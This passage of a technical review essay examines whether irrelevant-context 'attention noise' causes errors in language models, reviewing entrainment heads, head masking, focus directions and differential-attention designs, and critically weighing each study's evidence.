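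All the unmasked scores on these two tasks are even percentages, while many of the masked scores are odd. This suggests that the two sets of scores come from different numbers of questions, perhaps 50 for the unmasked scores and 100 for the masked ones. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 7 points.

The average can hide new errors too. Adding one extra abstract slightly raised Pythia's score on PubMedQA, and the mask then lowered it from 66% to 57%. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses a more informative measure. It blocks attention to irrelevant images in the middle layers of a model that answers questions about images, then counts separately how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong.

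The 97.6% recovery from patching the final position is weak evidence about where the damage arose. At each step of the reply, the researchers replaced the whole vector at that position with the vector from a clean run. In Llama, they did this with only two of 32 layers left. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from this vector alone, so a patch there would reproduce the clean prediction exactly, wherever the damage arose. The patch also needs the clean prompt, which nobody has in practice.

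### Contextual entrainment

Intrusion heads promote words from the irrelevant text. An earlier study, *Llama See, Llama Do*, had already found heads that do this. It introduced the term "contextual entrainment" for a model's tendency to give a higher logit to any token that has appeared in the prompt. The researchers tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?" Before the question, they placed a related fact about bananas, an unrelated fact about Canada, a false statement, or one random word such as "Promotion".

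Each kind of context raised the probability of the words in it, and false statements did so more strongly than true ones. The probability often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, though usually from a very low level. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, so if "A B" appears early in a prompt, they make "B" more likely after the next "A". Entrainment differs because it makes "B" more likely even if "A" is not repeated.

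To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads an on/off switch. They trained the switches to maximize the right answer's lead over the distractor, with a penalty for each head switched off. This procedure switched off 36 heads for questions about capitals and between 30 and 110 for other kinds of fact. The table shows the effect on capitals that were not used to train the switches.

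| Measure | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distractor | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of the distractor | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

With the 36 heads turned off, context raised the distractor's logit by 0.14 instead of 4.24. Accuracy on simple spelling and translation tasks fell by at most 3 points.

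But entrainment caused no errors in this test. The right answer ranked first in all four conditions, and context raised its logit even with all heads on. Its logit was still 7.69 higher than the distractor's, making it about 2,200 times as probable. So a model can strongly promote a word from irrelevant text and still answer correctly. For some other kinds of fact, such as the inside colours of fruit, the lead was only about 1, so entrainment could matter more there.

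*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) also found that irrelevant text can promote a wrong word without much reducing support for the right answer. The paper compared models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters from one family. Larger models copied random words more, with the logit boost for a random word rising from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. The change in the right answer's logit only moved from +0.10 to −0.21. Larger models also resisted false statements better, with the boost from those statements falling from 9.69 to 2.30.

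If entrainment (the promotion of words from the context) caused most of the lost accuracy, switching off the responsible heads should restore most of it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested this on six models. Adding a true but irrelevant statement, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Switching off a shared set of 2% to 4% of heads roughly halved entrainment but raised accuracy by only 3.8 points. Switching off heads chosen separately for each kind of fact removed almost all the entrainment but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. It also lowered accuracy on questions without context by 6.8 points, so side effects may have hidden some of the benefit. Even so, most of the loss seems to have causes other than entrainment.

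*Llama See, Llama Do* concluded that each kind of fact has its own entrainment heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, revise this. They searched across 19 kinds of relation at once and selected 80 heads, 75 of which also appeared in at least one search on a single relation. Switching off these shared heads recovered 146% of the right answer's lost lead, while heads chosen for the relation being tested recovered 140% and random heads recovered nothing. Recovery above 100% means that the intervention did more than undo the distractor's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can improve simply because an intervention damages the wrong answer, but in a further check, switching off the shared heads barely affected ordinary fact completion.

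Intrusion heads and entrainment heads seem to be different groups. None of the 36 entrainment heads for capitals is among Llama's top 20 intrusion heads, but this is weak evidence because the overlap expected by chance is only 0.7 heads. Their positions differ much more clearly. The last third of the layers contains 17 of the 20 intrusion heads but only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

Irrelevant text can also promote an answer that doesn't appear in the prompt. In an example from *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked for the original language of *A Secret*. Placing "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" before the question changed the answer from "French" to "Japanese". The model seems to have combined the kind of answer requested, a language, with a fact about Honda. Disabling heads that used the context changed the answer back to "French", so those heads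 helped cause this error. Across 39 kinds of fact, irrelevant context lowered Llama-3's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but it changed 38.3% of the answers. Many of the changed answers must have been wrong both before and after.

### What a total of attention noise hides

Kukreja and colleagues also changed the content available to the intrusion heads while leaving their attention noise almost the same. They replaced the keys and values of the irrelevant text with those of neutral filler of the same length. In Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, the right answer became more probable, while total attention to that part of the prompt changed by at most 0.005. Attention may still have shifted between individual tokens, which can't be seen from the total.

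The total also doesn't show where the attention came from. When short irrelevant text was added, Llama's intrusion heads gave it 0.09 of their attention, with 0.08 coming from the attention sink and only 0.01 from the words that state the relation. In GPT-2 XL, the irrelevant text received 0.25, with 0.11 coming from the sink and 0.09 from the relation words. Taking attention from a sink may have very little effect on the answer.

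Some attention that looks like noise is useful. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that suppressing Llama-3.1-8B's attention to misspelled words lowered its accuracy. Those words were part of the problem the model had to solve, and they contained information it couldn't get elsewhere.

When a prompt contained both helpful and irrelevant context, masking all the context in the selected heads lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, so using a mask in practice requires knowing which text is irrelevant. Most evidence for intrusion heads comes from base models of about 7 billion parameters and from distractors that researchers added in a controlled way. Kukreja and colleagues also tried the ten-head mask on factual prompts in an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised the right answer's logit by 0.006 with short irrelevant text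 and lowered it by 0.017 with long irrelevant text.

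## Does reducing attention noise make models more reliable?

If attention noise causes errors, models with less of it should make fewer. Several teams have built or fine-tuned models to reduce it, and most of these models score somewhat higher than ordinary transformers. But the methods also change other things, such as the number of parameters or the stability of training, and accuracy often doesn't change in step with attention noise. There is stronger evidence that increasing answer attention improves accuracy. When researchers made twenty heads of a small model attend to the right document, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

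### Forcing heads to attend to the evidence

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that result. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They ranked the model's 672 heads by how much attention each gave to that document while the model wrote its reply. Only 5 of the top 20 were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

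When the model answered correctly, the top head gave the relevant document 0.29 of its attention and the strongest distractor 0.13. When the model failed a question that it could answer when given only the relevant document, the head gave the relevant document 0.11 and the strongest distractor 0.20. As in Liu's trials, this difference could simply reflect which document the model was already using, so the team changed the weights directly. They raised each head's total weight on the relevant document from $\pi$ to $\pi^{\tau}$ and rescaled its other weights so that the sum remained 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, a weight of 0.20 becomes 0.85.

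| Prompt and intervention | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 19 irrelevant documents only | 27.6% |
| 20 documents, top 20 heads barely attend to the relevant one | 32.0% |
| 20 documents, no intervention | 59% |
| Relevant document only | 84.7% |
| 20 documents, top 20 heads attend mostly to the relevant one | 91.6% |

A milder version of the same change in up to 20 random heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Attention in the selected heads therefore strongly affects whether the model finds the answer.

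The experiment raises answer attention and lowers attention noise at the same time, but the last two rows help separate the two effects. The model scored 84.7% with no distractors in the prompt. The further 7 points gained with the intervention can't come from removing distraction, so the intervention must also help the model use the relevant document. It's a good experiment, but it isn't a practical remedy because someone has to mark the relevant document first.

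### More answer attention without less noise

Zhu and colleagues avoided the need for marks by learning two vectors for each head, which they call focus directions. They added one vector to all the head's queries and the other to all its keys. They trained these vectors to maximize attention to the relevant document, then applied them to new prompts without indicating which document was relevant. Accuracy on the 20-document questions rose from 59.4% to 67.1%.

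Attention to the irrelevant documents didn't fall, and sometimes it rose slightly. The extra attention to the relevant document came mainly from the attention sink. This is probably because the training prompts contained no irrelevant documents. Those prompts could train the vectors to move attention from the sink to documents, but they included no examples of favoring a relevant document over an irrelevant one.

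So accuracy can rise while attention noise stays the same or increases. But stronger steering lowered accuracy, which fell to 45.8% at the highest strength tested. At that strength, the top head's attention to the relevant document was 0.34, about the same as its attention to the strongest distractor. The relevant document's lead over the strongest distractor again seems more informative than total noise.

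The benefit mostly disappeared on HELMET, a broader set of long-context tasks. At 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, steering towards the context changed the average scores of five models by between −1.2 and +0.7 points. A few tasks improved much more. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 48% to 63% on one retrieval test. The team also reports that steering in one direction or the other improved 34 of 48 task categories, or 71%. But they tried four settings, and if all four and the baseline differed only by chance, at least one setting would beat the baseline about 80% of the time, which is more often than they found.

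### Adding a second attention map to a trained model

Wu, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient OpAmp Adaptation for Zoom Attention to Golden Contexts*, tested a fine-tuning method on prompts with noisy retrieved documents. They named it after the operational amplifier, an electronic component that amplifies the difference between two signals. Small trainable networks called adapters turn a head's queries and keys into two versions, which produce two attention maps, $M^+$ and $M^-$. The model combines them as

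$$\bar M = K\,(M^+ - M^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}(M^+ + M^-)$$

where $K$ sets how strongly the difference counts. If the two maps give the relevant document 0.12 and 0.10 and $K$ is 10, the combined weight is $10 \times 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.31$. The combined weights always sum to 1, so they are easier to compare with ordinary attention than the weights in a differential head, although some can still be negative.

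The team plotted the attention that Llama-3.1-8B gave to six documents, the fourth of which was relevant. In the base model, attention mostly increased towards the end of the prompt, whichever document was relevant. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the relevant document's share slightly. With the new method, the relevant document got more attention than any other, and its share was highest with $K = 10$.

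The comparison model was a second copy of the base model, trained on the same 500,000 examples with QLoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It averaged 52.4 on ten benchmarks, and the best model with two attention maps averaged 55.4. The training data therefore can't explain the difference, but the extra parameters might. If each adapter processes a full query or key vector, the adapters add roughly 340 million trainable parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model.

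A further test varied the share of irrelevant documents in the prompt. The table compares QLoRA with the new method at $K = 10$.

| Benchmark | No irrelevant documents: QLoRA | No irrelevant documents: two maps | 90% irrelevant: QLoRA | 90% irrelevant: two maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 89.8 | 91.2 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| QuAC | 27.5 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 26.5 |
| QReCC | 36.5 | 40.8 | 35.4 | 39.8 |

The average gain is 2.2 points without irrelevant documents and 2.5 points with them, so the method seems to make the model better at answering questions from documents in general, and only slightly better at resisting distractors. If it worked mainly by cancelling attention to irrelevant documents, most of the gain should disappear when there are none. However, some noise remains in that condition, because even a relevant document contains sentences that don't help with the question.

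The results for hallucination don't match the attention plot either. FaithEval tests whether a model's answers stay faithful to a context that may be contradictory, false or missing the answer. QLoRA scored 47.3, and the new method scored 58.3 with $K = 1$ and 57.8 with $K = 10$. That is a large improvement, but the score was no higher at the setting where the relevant document got the most attention, and it fell to 51.6 with $K = 20$.

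A 72-billion-parameter version averaged 72.6 on six benchmarks, slightly above GPT-4o's 71.8. The two models differ in almost every respect, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the attention maps.

### What produces the gains of differential attention?

The same question arises for *Differential Transformer*, which attributes its model's better retrieval to subtracting one attention map from another. Kong and colleagues found negative attention weights, more variety among heads and more stable training in their own differential model, and they credit these instead. Having fewer heads doesn't explain the variety, because an ordinary model with half as many, wider heads didn't show it.

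Kong and colleagues' method for adapting trained models, DEX, gives a partial test of whether a model needs to subtract attention maps at all, because it keeps the ordinary softmax. In the half of each layer's heads that spread their attention most widely, it changes the output $O$ to

$$O' = O - \lambda f(O)$$

where $f$ is a learned linear map. After training on 887 million tokens, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at finding city numbers in long texts rose from 66.9% to 78.3%, even though all its attention weights were still positive and summed to 1.

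Kong and colleagues nevertheless see this as a form of noise cancelling, because their estimate of "effective" answer attention rose from 0.06 to 0.19. But they calculate that estimate from the head outputs, which DEX changes directly, so the increase doesn't show that the heads attended more to the answer. The actual attention weights may also have changed, since the team retrained the matrices that produce the keys. The retrieval test compares DEX with the original Llama, so some of the gain could come from further training on long texts.

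The general benchmarks do control for the training texts, because all the methods were fine-tuned on the same ones. DEX raised Llama-3.2-3B's average on eleven benchmarks from 60.2 to 64.2, while the best of six other fine-tuning methods reached 61.9. One of the six updates all the model's weights, so having more trainable parameters can't explain DEX's lead. However, the lead comes from a single benchmark, WSC, which asks whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. DEX scored 63.5% on it, and several other models in the study scored exactly 36.5%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if DEX always gave one answer on a yes-or-no test and those models always gave the other. On the other ten benchmarks, DEX averaged 64.3 and LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, averaged 64.4.

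*NDT* (2026), a paper on sentiment analysis, suggests another explanation, that the two maps help because they specialize in different aspects of the text. It suggests that a model should combine them constructively instead of subtracting one from the other.

### Variations on the subtraction

Three related designs test parts of the noise-cancelling explanation. In DINT, Cang and colleagues add a third map to differential attention, meant to strengthen tokens important to the whole text. DINT's average answer attention was a quarter higher than the differential model's (0.40 compared with 0.32), but its accuracy in the hardest 4,000-token retrieval test was only slightly higher (88% compared with 85%).

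The third map also seems unlikely to work as intended. It applies a softmax to the average attention that each token has received. These averages lie between 0 and 1, so no token can get more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another. In a long text, the map is therefore nearly uniform. The accuracy and attention figures for the two older models match the originals exactly.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Grouped Differential Attention*, asked how many heads should compute the map that the model subtracts. They trained models of 0.9 billion parameters with 48 heads each, and let several of the main heads share one subtracted map. The model with an even split averaged 36.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.1 for 36 main heads and 12 subtraction heads, and 36.1 for 44 main heads and 4 subtraction heads. All the models had the same computing budget, so the comparison is fair,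 but the differences are small. A model apparently doesn't need to use half its heads for subtracting noise. The team didn't measure attention or test long prompts, so the result is weak evidence about distraction.

The third design applies subtraction to Mamba, an architecture that passes information along the text through a running state and has no softmax. In *Differential Mamba*, Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025) first duplicated the component that moves information between tokens and subtracted one copy's output from the other's. This did worse than the ordinary model. Doing the same with complete blocks, which also contain other processing, lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 20.41 to 20.01 in a 12-layer model. If subtraction helped mainly by cancelling noise in how tokens exchange information, the first version would probably have helped too.

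### Is some attention noise useful?

Kobyzev and colleagues define attention noise as attention to special tokens and punctuation, and argue that models shouldn't remove it completely. Their Integral Transformer treats noise as random variation in the attention scores, which averaging should reduce. Each head splits its queries and keys into $S$ shorter pieces, usually eight, computes a score from each piece, and averages the scores before the softmax.

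In their models with 1.2 billion parameters, differential attention moved much of this attention to content words, function words and numbers. The Integral Transformer mostly fell between the ordinary and differential models, and had the highest average on eight short benchmarks. The table also shows averages for the researchers' long-context tests, grouped by task.

| Tests | Ordinary | Differential | Integral |
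|---|---|---|---|
| Eight short benchmarks | 47.2 | 47.6 | 48.9 |
| Questions on one document | 15.1 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Questions on several documents | 9.4 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Summaries | 8.0 | 7.2 | 11.4 |
| Code completion | 8.6 | 16.3 | 16.9 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 6.7 | 3.4 | 14.8 |

The differential model did worse than the ordinary one on all six tests that ask questions about documents, where ignoring irrelevant text should matter most. This is evidence against a general gain in reliability, but the test was harsh. The team trained the models on texts of 2,048 tokens and extended them to about 8,000 without the extra long-text training that the original differential model received, and most scores were very low.

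The comparisons on short benchmarks control for more differences between the models, which had about the same number of parameters and the same training data. Kobyzev and colleagues also report that training was equally fast and stable. But the prompts in these benchmarks have no added distractors, so the results can't show whether the Integral Transformer resists distraction.

It is also doubtful that averaging out noise produced the gain. If a query $q$ and a key $k$ of length $d$ each consist of $S$ pieces, the average score is

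$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{q^s \cdot k^s}{\sqrt{d/S}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}\cdot\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

because the products of the pieces add up to the product of the whole vectors. This is the ordinary attention score divided by $\sqrt{S}$, or about 2.8 for eight pieces. The model therefore starts training with flatter attention, which it can undo by learning larger queries and keys. The pieces may also encode a token's position differently from a full-length vector. These changes, or chance, are more likely explanations for the higher scores than the removal of random noise.

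The results for different layers also suggest that less noise isn't always better. Using the new attention in all layers gave an average of 48.2, while using it only in the upper half gave 48.9. In a smaller model, using it only in the lower half did worse than ordinary attention (39.0 against 39.8).

### Larger models

Independent teams that trained differential models found smaller benefits than the original retrieval results might suggest. Kobyzev and colleagues' version scored 0.4 points higher than an ordinary transformer on short benchmarks, and a 0.4-billion-parameter version by Kong and colleagues scored 0.5 points higher. Neither test repeated the original long-context experiment. Lim and colleagues at Motif Technologies write that few developers have used differential attention in large-scale training, and cite their company's 2.6-billion-parameter model as one exception.

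Four of the original researchers did the largest training runs. In January 2026, Ye and colleagues described a second version, which they were training on trillions of tokens in several models, including one with about 30 billion parameters. After a trillion tokens, the new version's prediction loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's. It was also lower than that of an ordinary transformer with extra heads to match the new version's number of parameters, so the parameters alone don't explain the improvement.

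But the new version also trained more stably, particularly at high learning rates, where the ordinary model's loss jumped suddenly. It also calculates $\lambda$ separately for each token and head, which lets a head reduce its output almost to zero without using an attention sink. Ye and colleagues emphasize these advantages and argue that the design would be worthwhile even if it only matched the ordinary model's loss. They had not yet tested it on long-context tasks, so the lower loss doesn't show that it is less easily distracted.

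A better test would compare this version with a gated model like the one Qiu and colleagues built, which greatly reduces sinks without subtracting a second map. Researchers could train both to the same loss, then add distractors to their prompts. If the differential model lost less accuracy, sink removal and better training would be unlikely explanations, and the case for noise cancelling would be much stronger.
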